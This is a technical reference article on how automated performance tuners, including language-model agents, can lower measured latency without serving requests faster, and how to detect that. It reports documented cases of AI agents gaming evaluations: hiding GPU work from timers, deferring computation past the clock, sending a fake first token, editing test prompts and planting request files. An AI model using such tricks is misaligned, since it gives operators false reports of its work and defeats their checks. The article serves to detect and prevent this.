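# Detecting measurement tampering by automated performance tuners

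## What automated tuners optimize and how their results are measured

An automated performance tuner is a program that changes a system's settings or code, measures the result and keeps the changes that score better. Engineers run tuners on databases, operating-system schedulers and the servers behind large language models, usually to shorten the time users wait for a reply. A tuner may report shorter waiting times when part of the gain comes from requests that the system never served or the test never timed. If those were the slow requests, the reported times fall even though nobody got an answer sooner.

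Research on language models has produced some methods for detecting a related problem, called measurement tampering. How far these methods apply to tuners depends on what a tuner contains and which requests are included in its measurements.

### The tuner's loop

A tuner repeatedly proposes a change, runs the system under load to measure the effect, turns the measurements into a score, and keeps the change if the score beats the best so far. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, describes a similar cycle in which operators measure a service, compare the figures with the target, work out what has to change, and change it.

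*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) frames the task as an optimization problem. Each candidate *a* has a true cost *J(a)* and either meets or fails the requirements for correctness, security and service. The tuner cannot observe either directly. It receives feedback *F(a)*, such as test results or a measured latency, and has *k* attempts to find the lowest-cost candidate that meets the requirements. Because *F* is only a proxy, a candidate can do well on *F* and still cost more, or break a requirement, once deployed.

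Measurement is the resource-intensive step in tuning. *ECO* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tunes how a language-model server divides its work among graphics processors and how fast those processors run. On one type of hardware, its search spaces contain between 2,700 and 22,950 permitted configurations, and the budget allows 16 attempts. Each attempt requires deploying the server, warming it up, replaying a workload and collecting the readings. With so few attempts, one misleading reading can affect much of the search.

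Tuners optimize different metrics. ECO minimizes energy subject to a latency limit. *FlashVector* (2026) describes an agent that tunes production model servers and records the throughput each configuration sustains at a fixed latency target. The agent then tries the chosen configuration on shadow traffic (a copy of live requests) and adopts or discards it depending on the result. Other tuners minimize latency itself. If the latency measurement is incomplete, a bad candidate can score well where latency is the objective or pass where it is a limit.

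### Three kinds of tuner

Some techniques for detecting tampering examine the inside of the optimizer, so it matters what there is to find.

Feedback rules and hill climbers store little more than the current settings, some recent measurements and perhaps the best score so far. A feedback rule computes a correction from the latest readings. For example, the load manager that Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma (2026) describe in *How Uber Conquered Database Overload* adjusts queue timeouts and concurrency limits based on live latency and error rates. Such a rule skips part of the loop because it never compares candidates. A hill climber tries settings close to the current one and moves only if the score improves. SLO-Tuner, which Atinafu, Lin and Cohen (2026) present in *Improving LLM performance through black-box online tuning*, adjusts a handful of settings on a language-model server this way.

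Model-based optimizers use a statistical model to predict the scores of untried settings. The database tuner in *DOT* (2026) starts from earlier measurements or, if there are none, from ten random configurations. It fits a Gaussian process, which gives each untried configuration a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. The tuner then applies a selection rule to those predictions to pick the next configuration, benchmarks it, and adds the result to the data.

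*SLO-Guard* (Lysenstøen, 2026) uses a different model for the same purpose on vLLM, a widely used language-model server. After an exploratory phase that ends around the seventh of 15 trials, the tuner estimates the density of good trials and of bad trials across the space of settings, then proposes candidates with the highest ratio of good to bad density. It records crashed runs as extremely bad trials.

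In both cases, the fitted model relates settings to scores but has no information about why a score is good. If measured latency fell at some setting because slow requests were left out of the count, the model predicts low latency at nearby settings, and the search moves toward them.

In the third kind, a language model writes new policy code. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a model write complete Linux schedulers, the programs that determine which task runs on which processor and when. The system first measures the workload under the standard scheduler and sets the latency target as a fraction of that baseline. The model drafts a plan in structured pseudo-code and turns it into a program, which the system compiles, loads into a running kernel and benchmarks. A repair procedure handles compilation and loading errors, and if performance is disappointing, the system reports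 this to the model so that it can try another strategy. In one plan, for the Redis database, the model states the objective as minimizing tail latency while background work keeps at least 85% of the throughput it had under the standard scheduler.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes how such systems generally work. A prompt contains the problem and some earlier solutions, a language model writes or edits code, an evaluator runs the code on fixed workloads and scores it, and a selector picks stored solutions for the next prompt. The evaluator is usually a simulator, because simulators run much faster than real systems, whose code is often too long for a model to read at once.

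Open-source frameworks apply different rules for which programs to keep. OpenEvolve archives higher-scoring programs without a separate correctness check, GEPA requires an improvement on a small batch before it runs the full evaluation, and ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs judged correct. These rules matter because a tuner can do more by writing code than by changing settings. A hill climber can drop requests only if one of its settings allows it, whereas a language model can write a new way of dropping them.

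### Latency, load and missing requests

Latency is the time between a request and its response, and the measured value depends on when the clock starts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server whose queue holds ten times as many requests as the server has threads, each of which handles one request at a time. If a thread needs 100 milliseconds per request, a request that joins a full queue takes 1.1 seconds, including one second in the queue. A clock that starts when a thread picks up the request would show 100 milliseconds.

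Latencies vary widely within one run, so engineers summarize them by percentiles. Google describes a service where a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds and 5% of requests take 20 times as long. Suppose that, of 1,000 such requests, 950 take 50 milliseconds and 50 take one second. The mean is 97.5 milliseconds and the median, or 50th percentile, is 50 milliseconds. The p99 latency, the response time that 99% of the counted requests do not exceed, is one second.

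The p99 shows the slow tail that the mean hides, provided the test counts the slow requests. Google therefore recommends that the definition of any such indicator specify which requests it includes. The number of requests also matters. Each SLO-Guard trial sends five, so its p99 is effectively the latency of the slowest request.

A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target for a service, such as a p99 latency of at most 1.2 seconds. A run with 1,000 counted requests meets that target if at least 990 of them finish within 1.2 seconds.

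Goodput is the number of requests per second completed within the SLO. If a server answers 1,000 requests in 50 seconds, 900 of them within the SLO of 1.2 seconds, its throughput is 20 requests per second and its goodput is 18. Lysenstøen instead counts the output tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) of requests that meet the limits, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts work that finishes before the client's timeout. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) asks engineers to maximize goodput while keeping p99 within limits.

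Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that a busy system can serve the rest. Google gives the example of a group of servers that can handle 1,000 requests per second and suddenly receives 1,200. Without protection, the servers run short of resources, crash or miss deadlines, and the rate of successful replies falls well below 1,000 per second. Rejecting 200 requests per second can prevent this. A simple method is to return an error immediately to any request that arrives while more than a set number are in progress. A fall in the number of served requests therefore does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

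Offered requests are all the requests that clients sent, or would have sent on schedule, whether or not the system served them. Google's example has 1,200 per second. The missing share is the fraction of offered requests that have no latency value in the tuner's score. If the score leaves out the 200 refusals, the missing share is 200/1,200, or about 17%. If the score counts each refusal's latency as the full timeout, the missing share is zero and the p99 rises to the timeout.

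The words "would have sent" matter because of how tests generate traffic. *LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) distinguishes two methods. Under closed-loop load, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the reply, pause for some "think time" and send the next. Under open-loop load, requests are sent on a schedule, typically at random intervals with a set average rate, without waiting for replies.

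If ten closed-loop users each pause for 1.5 seconds after every reply, and replies take 0.5 seconds, each user sends a request every two seconds and together they send 300 a minute. If a bad configuration slows replies to 3.5 seconds, each cycle takes five seconds and the total drops to 120 a minute. An open-loop test at the original rate sends 300 a minute in both cases.

Liu rejects closed-loop tests because they automatically send less load to an overloaded system, which makes its tail latency look healthy. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026) raises the same objection to tools that fix the number of concurrent requests, because this limit caps the arrival rate and hides the latency spikes that real traffic would cause.

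Upadhyaya and Mishra nevertheless prefer closed-loop tests for chat services. People in a conversation read one reply before they write the next message, and a stream of unrelated requests doesn't reproduce that. The disagreement is largely about which users' traffic the test should imitate. If a small, fixed group of people uses the service, the slower sending matches real behaviour. If users arrive independently, the 180 requests that the closed-loop test never sent should be counted as offered requests, and the missing share is 60%. LLMRunner's open-loop mode accepts a cap on requests in progress, and an open-loop test that hits its cap presumably falls behind its schedule too.

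### Measurement tampering

Measurement tampering means making several measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a simulated vault that should hold a diamond. Three sensors check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in a printed description. In one example, the code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and overwrites the other two checks, so all three sensors indicate that the diamond is still there.

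Tuning resembles the diamond example, with quick replies in place of the diamond. Operators want every user to get one, but they look at mean latency, p99 latency and perhaps an error rate, and the tuner's search favours whatever improves those figures. Several of these figures can be wrong at once because the mean and the p99 are calculated from the same list of counted requests, so removing the slowest entries lowers both.

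Roger and colleagues treat measurement tampering as one type of specification gaming, the broader problem of optimizers that score well on a measure without achieving what its designers intended. They use the narrower term only for cases where multiple measurements fail, so strictly speaking it does not cover a tuner measured only by a single latency figure.

Cheng and colleagues consider performance work especially suitable for automated search because candidate solutions are easy to check. For example, anyone can test whether a load balancer schedules all the tasks assigned to it. This is a good argument when someone has written the test. Cheng and colleagues also warn that generated solutions are only as strong as their evaluators.

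Roger and colleagues hope to catch tampering by using the model's own knowledge of it. The three kinds of tuner differ most in whether they could have such knowledge. A language model that has just written a scheduler might have it, whereas a hill climber stores only a few settings and a score.

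## How a tuner can improve a latency figure without serving requests faster

A tuner has at least four ways to lower its measured latency without making the system faster. It can give up on slow requests, leave failures out of the statistics, move work outside the timed interval, or test the system under a lighter load. None of these requires intent, because the search keeps whatever scores better. Researchers have documented tuners that abandoned requests or other work, moved work outside the timed interval, or ran under a lighter load, although some did so by accident and several were optimizing cost or throughput instead of latency. The evidence on leaving out failures is weaker. One published tuner, SLO-Tuner, scores configurations in a way that could reward it, but the SLO-Tuner paper does not report that this happened.

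### Abandoning requests and other work

Goodput excludes late requests, so a server can drop a request that has already missed its target without lowering its goodput. Dropping it also frees time for requests that can still succeed.

Suppose a server answers one request at a time, needs one second for each, and has an SLO of five seconds. Five requests are waiting, all of them already late, when five new ones arrive. If the server works through the queue in order, the new requests finish after six to ten seconds, so all ten are late and goodput is zero. If it drops the five old requests, the new ones finish after one to five seconds and all meet the SLO. Goodput over those five seconds is one request per second, but five users get no answer. The other five get theirs sooner, so the drop alone does not determine whether this is tampering.

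Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, consider this unacceptable for language-model services, because losing an answer is worse for a user than waiting for it. The version of goodput they criticize counts tokens:

goodput = (1/*T*) × Σ *n*ᵣ × [1 if every token of request *r* meets its deadline, otherwise 0]

Here *T* is the length of the period and *n*ᵣ is the number of tokens in the reply. A 200-token reply with one late token counts the same as no reply.

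The same work describes how a server can improve another metric by delaying its output. Language-model servers usually stream their replies, and engineers track the time between tokens, especially the longest gaps. If a server sends ten tokens almost at once and then stalls for a second, the longest gap is one second. If it instead holds the tokens in a buffer and releases one every 0.1 seconds, the longest gap falls to 0.1 seconds, even though nine tokens arrive later and none arrives earlier.

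This works because the metric measures each token's deadline from the delivery of the previous token, so sending one token early makes the next one due sooner. When Wang and colleagues added such a buffer to the vLLM server, the gaps became nearly constant, but throughput and the time users spent waiting for something to read did not change.

Their remedy is a metric called smooth goodput. Token *i* gets the deadline *dᵢ* = *V* × *i*, where *V* reflects how fast the user reads, so the deadlines no longer depend on when the server sent earlier tokens. If *tᵢ* is the time at which token *i* arrives, the user's idle time *l*ᵣ is the largest value of *tᵢ* − *dᵢ* in the reply. The formulas are then:

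benefit of request *r* = *n*ᵣ − α × *f*(*l*ᵣ)

smooth goodput = total benefit / *T*

The function *f* converts idle time into lost value, and the weight α, set to 5 in the experiments, determines how much waiting matters. If we assume for this example that *f* is the idle time in seconds, a 200-token reply that keeps the user waiting for four seconds is worth 200 − 5 × 4 = 180, compared with zero under ordinary goodput.

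Under this metric, a server usually scores higher by finishing a late reply, and holding tokens back doesn't raise its score. But if the penalty for further waiting would exceed the value of the rest of the reply, the server still scores higher by dropping the request, and a larger α makes this happen sooner.

A tuner can also abandon requests by mistake. In *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents built complete model servers and chose how many user sessions each server would handle at once. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, tightened its server's admission rule to protect the time per output token. It tested the change with a short prompt and a replay that completed 11 requests. Under the new rule, prompts within a certain length range could never start, even when no other requests were running, and the final evaluation stalled on a prompt of 315,000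 tokens. ServerBench scores only servers that can run the whole workload, so this one failed. A tuner that checked only completed requests could have kept the rule.

Tuners that write code can skip other kinds of work. Cheng and colleagues asked language models to balance the load of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many specialized parts ("experts"). One generated program balanced the load well across processors by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In a task about copying data cheaply between clouds, a program appeared to cut the cost by 90% by leaving some partitions of the data unsent. In another, about placing models on graphics processors, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without a limit.

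The unsent partitions are the closest parallel to dropped requests, since in both cases skipping part of the work lowers the measured figure.

Cheng and colleagues fixed the load balancer's evaluation by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The other two programs came from runs in which the model could rewrite the whole file. The authors recommend starting with diff-based edits, in which the model changes only a marked block of code and the memory limit can sit outside that block. If the search later needs full rewrites to find more varied solutions, engineers should first remove any code the model has no reason to change. The authors also suggest evaluators that combine several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and include adversarial tests.

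Restricting which code a tuner can edit protects fixed limits and the surrounding code. This helps less when the editable block decides which work gets done, as a scheduler or an admission rule does, because the tuner can write a rule that drops slow requests without editing anything else. A direct requirement, such as one copy of every expert, is more useful there because it specifies what the program must include.

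### Leaving failures out of the statistics

Dropping a slow request lowers p99 latency only if the request also disappears from the list of latencies, or enters it with a smaller value. SLO-Tuner, the hill climber for language-model servers, removes such requests from the list: Atinafu and colleagues exclude failed requests, such as those that time out or lose their connection, when they compute percentiles. The tuner then gives each configuration this score:

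score = goodput − 5 × max(0, p99 − 1.2) − hardware cost

Goodput is in requests per second, p99 is in seconds, and the SLO is 1.2 seconds. The weight of 5 is meant to make even a modest violation outweigh a comparable gain in throughput. The hardware cost is a small penalty for settings that use more resources, and it is 0.32 at the starting configuration.

Suppose a 30-second run has 300 requests, of which 294 finish within 1.2 seconds and 6 take 2.0 seconds. Goodput is 294/30 = 9.8. Only 98% of the requests finish within 1.2 seconds, so the p99 is 2.0 seconds and the penalty is 5 × 0.8 = 4.0. The score is 5.8 before hardware cost.

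Now suppose the tuner can also set a timeout, and tries 1.5 seconds. The six slow requests become failures and drop out of the percentiles. Goodput remains 9.8, because late requests never counted towards it. The p99 comes from the 294 fast requests and is at most 1.2 seconds, so the penalty disappears and the score rises to 9.8. No request finishes sooner, and six users who would have had an answer after two seconds get an error instead.

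The timeout setting is a hypothetical example, and the paper reports no such behavior. SLO-Tuner adjusts only the number of simulated clients, the batch size and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to check. In the reported run, the tuner improved performance by turning speculative decoding off. The p99 latency fell from about 1.36 to 0.70 seconds, and goodput rose from about 8 to 15 requests per second. Excluding failures cannot by itself explain that result, because it does not increase goodput.

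In the example, 6 of the 300 requests are missing, or 2%. The penalty would still vanish if only four of the six slow requests failed, because 294 of the remaining 296, more than 99%, would be fast. A p99 depends on so few requests that losing little more than 1% of all requests can keep the slow tail from affecting it.

Counting each failure as a request that took the full timeout helps only partly. In the example, p99 would then be 1.5 seconds, the penalty 1.5 and the score 8.3, which still beats 5.8. The tuner can improve its score this way whenever it controls the timeout.

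The goodput term limits how far the tuner can shorten the timeout. With a timeout of 1.0 second, the server would also cut off requests that would have finished within the SLO, and goodput would fall. A tuner that minimizes p99 alone could keep shortening the timeout until few requests completed.

### Moving work outside the timed interval

Even when the system serves a request in full and the test counts it, the latency value can be wrong if some of the work happens before the clock starts or after it stops. Every request still has a latency value, so a check for missing values would not detect the problem.

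In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for Nvidia graphics processors, using the measured speedup as its reward. The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 workloads with reference implementations. A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench recorded the start and end times on the main stream only, and the model learned to put work on additional streams. KernelBench then recorded the end time while those streams were still computing, so the measured time left out their work.

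Early in Li and colleagues' project, 82 of the 250 generated programs ran work on additional streams that the timing code did not wait for. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, but the computation itself was no faster. They found that changing the prompt was not enough to stop this, so they changed the timing code to make the main stream wait for all the other streams before recording the end time. They report an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold for the finished system.

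Users of the code on GitHub found another way around the timer. A program could return an object that stored the inputs of a matrix multiplication and computed the result only when the test compared the output with the correct answer, after the clock had stopped. The result was right, so the program passed the correctness check. The timing code now checks, before it stops the clock, that the output is an ordinary array with memory allocated on the right device.

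These fixes deal with known exploits. To catch unknown ones, Li and colleagues added a model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps. It receives the three most similar cases from a database of earlier exploits as context. They also capped the reward so that one suspiciously fast program could not dominate training.

A tuner can also fake a speedup on a server that streams its replies, because a common metric measures only the time until the first token. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents two hours to speed up a language-model server. One task measured the time to first token on prompts of about 8,000 tokens, which the server has to process before it can produce any output. In two runs, which used different OpenAI models, the server sent a single space character before it began to process the prompt. The measured time fell below 3 milliseconds, compared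 with hundreds for the baseline. The real answer followed in the same stream, so the server could still pass the benchmark's accuracy test. A comment in one server's code named the fake first chunk.

An accuracy test can also miss cruder tricks. In another run, the server reported 118 million tokens per second, which is physically impossible on that hardware, yet it passed the test by answering 122 of 500 questions correctly, just above the minimum of 121.6. Yeon and colleagues relied on a second agent to catch such cases by reading the code, logs and transcripts. It flagged 11 of 180 runs for violations of various kinds. When people audited 50 runs, they found one violation that the agent had missed and no false alarms.

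The benchmark also included conventional search methods that could change only a server's documented options, so they could not write a fake first token. The best of them achieved an overall speedup of 11.5-fold on vLLM, compared with 8.1-fold for the best agent. In this test, letting agents write code therefore created a risk of tampering without a matching gain in speed, although the test predates the most recent models.

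### Lightening the test load

Latency depends on load, so a tuner can also improve the figure by reducing the load during the test. SLO-Tuner can do this because one of its settings is the number of closed-loop clients, which ranges from 2 to 16.

When Atinafu and colleagues varied only the number of simulated clients, goodput was 9.2 requests per second with 8 clients but 0.27 with 16, because most requests then missed the SLO. A tuner that started with 16 clients could therefore raise goodput greatly by simulating fewer. Real users would benefit only if the operator also limited concurrency on the live service, and requests above that limit would then wait or fail outside the measurement. Goodput does discourage very light loads, since it was only 2.6 with 2 clients. In the reported tuning run, the best configuration kept the initial 8 clients.

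Even with a fixed number of clients, a closed-loop test sends less when the system stalls, so it never records the delays that the unsent requests would have met. Engineers call this coordinated omission. *How NOT to measure latency*, a set of notes on a 2015 talk by the engineer Gil Tene, illustrates it with ten requests. The system stalls for ten seconds just before the fifth, and otherwise answers in 1 millisecond. These are the latencies, in milliseconds, that two kinds of client record:

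| Request | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client waits for each reply | 1 each | 10,001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client sends one request every millisecond | 1 each | 10,001 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 9,998 | 9,997 | 9,996 |

The waiting client sends request 6 only after the stall has ended, so that request is fast. The client that keeps to its schedule sends requests 6 to 10 during the stall and records how long each one took. The mean latency is about one second for the waiting client and six seconds for the client that keeps to its schedule.

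With only ten requests, the p99 is the slowest value and is the same whether the client waits for each response or sends on a fixed schedule. In a longer test, the p99 differs too. If the waiting client sends 1,000 requests and the stall hits one of them, the other 999 take 1 millisecond each, so the p99 is 1 millisecond. On a fixed schedule, nearly every request due after the stall began would be slow.

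A test client that waits for each response before sending its next request can mislead even a tuner that cannot alter the test. Suppose one setting answers every request in 2 milliseconds, while another answers in 1 millisecond but freezes for ten seconds once in every 1,000 requests. The client reports a p99 of 2 milliseconds for the first setting and 1 millisecond for the second, so the tuner keeps the setting that freezes.

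Less extreme stalls can have the same effect. Brooker, in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulates a server that is busy 80% of the time. Most requests take 0.1 milliseconds on average, but one in 1,000 takes 10 milliseconds. The p99 is below 1 millisecond with a single waiting client, but under open-loop load a queue builds up behind each slow request and the p99 exceeds 25 milliseconds. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) gives an example in which 96 of 100 requests take 1 millisecond and four take 250 milliseconds. A waiting client measures a 95th percentile of 1 millisecond, although the four slow requests together occupy the server for one second.

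How much delay a test misses depends on the number of clients. In *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking*, Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter (2017) ran the Yahoo! Cloud Serving Benchmark (YCSB), a widely used database test, against a simulated database that froze for one second while the test aimed to send 1,000 requests per second. Each YCSB thread waits for its reply, so with four threads only four requests could be in progress during the freeze. An open-loop client, which keeps to the schedule, would have sent about 1,000. As the researchers added threads, the mean latency that YCSB measured moved closer to the open-loop value. A tuner that sets the number of waiting clients, as SLO-Tuner does, therefore controls both the load on the server and how many delayed requests enter the statistics.

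The usual correction measures each request's latency from the time the request was scheduled to be sent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises being suspicious of any closed-loop benchmark that lacks this correction. YCSB has offered it since 2015, but it is off by default.

It is unclear how common the problem is in tests of language-model servers. Upadhyaya and Mishra describe open-loop load as the predominant method, but *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* reports that many tools have switched from fixed request rates to a fixed number of concurrent requests, because a single-process client can't keep up with fixed rates.

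Tuners that write code can change the test more directly. In CUDA-L1, some generated programs reduced the batch size or other task dimensions to have less to compute. In InferenceBench, one agent altered the speed test's prompts to share their opening text, which a server can process once and reuse, and then cut the prompts to a single token. Another agent read the evaluator's source code and planted a file of requests with shorter outputs. Neither change affected the final score, because the benchmark ran its own requests outside the agent's environment.

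A test can also be light by chance. In ServerBench, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised the number of simultaneous sessions from 10 to 16 and revised its scheduling. The score, which is the value of the tokens served on time per dollar of hardware cost, rose from 2.20 to 2.99. The agent noticed signs of overload but judged the extra value worth the added latency. Near its deadline, it submitted this configuration based on one completed 15-minute replay.

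That replay began, by chance, with unusually few parallel requests, near the 4th percentile of the workload generator's output. The final evaluation drew a typical workload, and the share of value that met the latency targets fell from 76.0% to 16.8%. The score fell to 0.48, although the server had not changed. Zhong and colleagues later compared the draw with 128 others from the same generator, which took less than eight seconds on an ordinary processor.

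## When dropping requests counts as tampering

If p99 latency falls after a server starts refusing requests, the tuner may have kept slow requests out of the measurement, or it may have prevented an overload. The latency chart can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an engineer needs to know how many requests went unanswered and whether dropping them improved service for the rest.

### Four explanations for a good latency figure

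| Explanation | Recorded latencies | Slow requests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading | Some are wrong | Counted, but with too low a value | A server sends a blank first token before it starts work |
| Selected sample | All correct | Missing | A timeout turns slow requests into failures, which the percentile leaves out |
| Badly chosen metric | All correct | Counted, but hidden by the summary | One percentile covers both common and rare kinds of request |
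| Legitimate load shedding | All correct | Fewer occur, because the server refuses some requests and reports the refusals | An overloaded server turns away the excess |

Most standard examples of measurement tampering involve false readings. In the vault example, the printout shows a diamond that is no longer there. Roger and colleagues also describe an AI that forges a bank's website to show an auditor nonexistent profits. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same research, gives the example of an AI that runs a power plant and hacks the electricity meters.

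The rock in the vault is an exception. It really is as hard as a diamond, so the hardness sensor works correctly, but hardness is a poor way to identify a diamond.

Dropping requests usually produces a selected sample. If a timeout removes six slow requests out of 300, SLO-Tuner would compute its percentiles from the other 294 under the rule that Atinafu and colleagues chose. A count of offered requests would reveal the omission, but a better clock would not, because all 294 values are correct.

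Including refused requests in latency figures can also distort them. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* describes a service that rejects 60% of its traffic. If it rejects each of those requests within a millisecond and counts the rejections as replies, its median latency is below a millisecond, however long the accepted requests take. Amazon's engineers therefore exclude failed requests from their latency metrics. Because the metrics then cover only successful requests, the engineers also record which clients and operations the service refused, and set alarms for any significant volume of refusals.

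A metric can include every request and still hide the slow ones. *Agar* (2026) examines Erlang, an autoscaler (a program that adds or removes servers). The target was a 95th-percentile latency of at most 300 milliseconds for each endpoint, meaning each kind of request the application accepts, but Erlang used one 95th percentile for all endpoints combined. That figure stayed within the target even though one endpoint, with less than 0.6% of the traffic, had a 95th percentile of about 1.1 seconds. The slowest 5% of requests can take any length of time without changing a 95th percentile, so a rare endpoint could fail completely without affecting it.

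### Why refusing requests can be right

An overloaded server can work at full capacity and still answer almost nobody in time. Yanacek explains that replies slow down until clients give up, which wastes the work already done, and many clients then send the request again. If a request passes through three services to reach a database, and each service tries its call up to three times, one user action can send the database 27 requests. These retries can keep the system overloaded.

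Refusing the excess early prevents this, so goodput stays roughly level as the load rises.

Dropping requests earlier can reduce the total number dropped. *PARD* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied applications that pass each request through several neural networks, such as an application that turns live video of a person into a virtual character. Existing systems dropped a request only when it had missed its deadline or was about to. Between 57% and 97% of the drops came in the second half of the sequence of networks, after earlier stages had spent time on the request.

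PARD estimates the delay across the whole sequence and drops doomed requests sooner. On 64 graphics processors, it achieved 16% to 176% more goodput than the existing systems, with a drop rate 1.6 to 17 times lower. Dropping the wrong requests can be worse than dropping none. Over some time windows, the existing systems had lower goodput than a server that never dropped anything.

### How Cinnamon and Bouncer choose what to refuse

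Cinnamon is the load shedder that Uber built for its services. Each request has a priority, and the rejector, one of Cinnamon's two main parts, refuses requests whose priority is too low. About every half second, a feedback controller adjusts the share to refuse, using this error value:

error = (requests joining the queue − requests leaving it for processing − unused processing slots) / requests leaving the queue

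A positive error means the queue is growing by more requests than the server has free slots for, so Cinnamon should refuse more. If 100 requests join, 80 leave and no slots are free, the error is 20/80 = 0.25. If 80 join, 80 leave and four slots are free, the error is −0.05, and Cinnamon should refuse fewer. The controller combines the latest error with the errors of the past 30 seconds, which keeps the refusal rate from swinging.

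The term for unused slots matters because the rejector has to keep the server fully used as well as keep the queue short. Uber points out that a rejector designed only to keep the queue short could refuse every request but one. Minimizing p99 alone rewards a tuner for the same behavior. In a test of a service that could handle about 1,300 requests per second, Cinnamon still accepted about 1,300 when the load rose to 6,500. It rejected about 80% of requests, but the server ran near full capacity.

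Cinnamon's other main part, described in Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* (2023), estimates how many requests the server can process at once. It compares recent latency, by default the 90th percentile, with a reference value and lowers the limit on concurrent requests when they take much longer. The latency sample includes only successful requests and leaves out the time they spent in Cinnamon's queue, so it is better suited to estimating the server's capacity than to reporting what users experience. But if overload made the slowest requests fail, measured latency could drop and the auto-tuner could raise the limit when it should lower it.

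An earlier version had a different fault. It periodically reset the reference value to the latest latency, so during a long overload slow replies came to count as normal and the auto-tuner kept raising the limit. The auto-tuner now also checks whether throughput has risen with the number of requests processed at once over the last 50 intervals. If throughput fell instead, it lowers the limit. This check is only partly independent of the latency measurement, because the auto-tuner calculates throughput from the same latency sample.

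Vaidya and colleagues report that Uber's overloaded databases handled 5,400 queries per second with Cinnamon, compared with 3,000 with an older limiter. The p99 latency of one type of write fell from 3.1 to 1.0 seconds. They do not give the share of queries refused, but the higher throughput suggests that latency did not improve simply because the databases did less work.

*Admission Control with Response Time Objectives for Low-latency Online Data Systems* (Xu and Colmenares, 2023) describes Bouncer, a system developed at LinkedIn whose latency goal covers only the queries it admits. For each new query, Bouncer estimates the wait in the queue and adds it separately to the median and the 90th-percentile processing times for that type of query. If either sum exceeds its target, Bouncer refuses the query.

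In a simulation with targets of 18 milliseconds for the median and 50 milliseconds for the 90th percentile, slow queries had a median processing time of 12.51 milliseconds, so Bouncer refused them once the estimated wait exceeded about 5.5 milliseconds. It could still accept fast queries, which had a median processing time of 0.38 milliseconds, when the wait was 17.6 milliseconds.

At 1.5 times the load the server could handle, Bouncer refused 98.46% of the slow queries but only 11.3% of all queries. The slow queries made up a tenth of the traffic and about 30% of the work. A server that refused queries at random would have to refuse about a third of them to shed as much work.

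Xu and Colmenares tested two ways to make Bouncer accept more slow queries. One guaranteed each query type a minimum acceptance rate, here 10%, and the other favoured types that Bouncer had refused more often than average. The refusal rate for slow queries fell to about 88% and 71% respectively, but total refusals rose to 12.1% and 13.3%, and the accepted slow queries missed their median latency target. A tuner that measured only the latency of served queries would choose the version that refuses almost every slow query.

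### A counting test

The following test is a proposal of this reference, not an established method: does the gain survive when every offered request counts and each failure carries a cost agreed beforehand? Suppose *m* is the missing share, *L* is the mean latency of the served requests in seconds, and *c* is the cost of a missing request, expressed as an equivalent wait in seconds. Then:

average cost = (1 − *m*) × *L* + *m* × *c*

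A change passes if it lowers the average latency for the same offered requests, counting each failed request as a latency of *c*. Operators who care about p99 can apply the same rule to the 99th percentile instead of the average. The tuner must not be able to change *c*. If *c* depended on the timeout, for example, the tuner could reduce the penalty for failures by shortening the timeout.

*Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) uses a stricter rule to compare language-model servers. Both versions receive the same prompts on the same schedule, the request and token counts must agree, and the new version may not introduce any failures. This rule suits a test below capacity, but it would forbid all load shedding.

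In the timeout example, dropping six requests that would each have taken two seconds does not speed up the other 294. The change is therefore an improvement only if users would rather get an error than wait two seconds.

**Shedding during overload.** Suppose a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 1,200 and processes them in order. Each second of overload adds 0.2 seconds to the wait. If clients give up after ten seconds, then after about 50 seconds nearly every request fails and the average cost is close to *c*. If the server instead refuses 200 requests per second and answers the rest in 0.1 seconds, the average cost is about 0.08 + *c*/6. With *c* = 10, shedding lowers the average cost from about 10 to about 1.75, so it passes easily.

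In a short burst, however, shedding can do worse than queueing. After ten seconds of the same overload, the longest wait is only about two seconds. If the queue then empties before more requests arrive, the 12,000 requests have waited about 12,000 seconds in total, whereas refusing 2,000 of them would count as 20,000 seconds. Shedding is also the worse choice when the server has spare capacity for the requests it refuses. Yanacek calls these refusals false positives and aims for a rate of zero.

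Cancelling a request whose caller has left is not tampering, because the request has already failed for the client and cancelling it frees time for others. However, the engineer has to count successes and failures at the client. A server that finishes such a request records a success, so in the server's log, cancelling appears to turn a success into a failure. Cancelling does count as tampering if the tuner made callers leave sooner by shortening how long clients wait.

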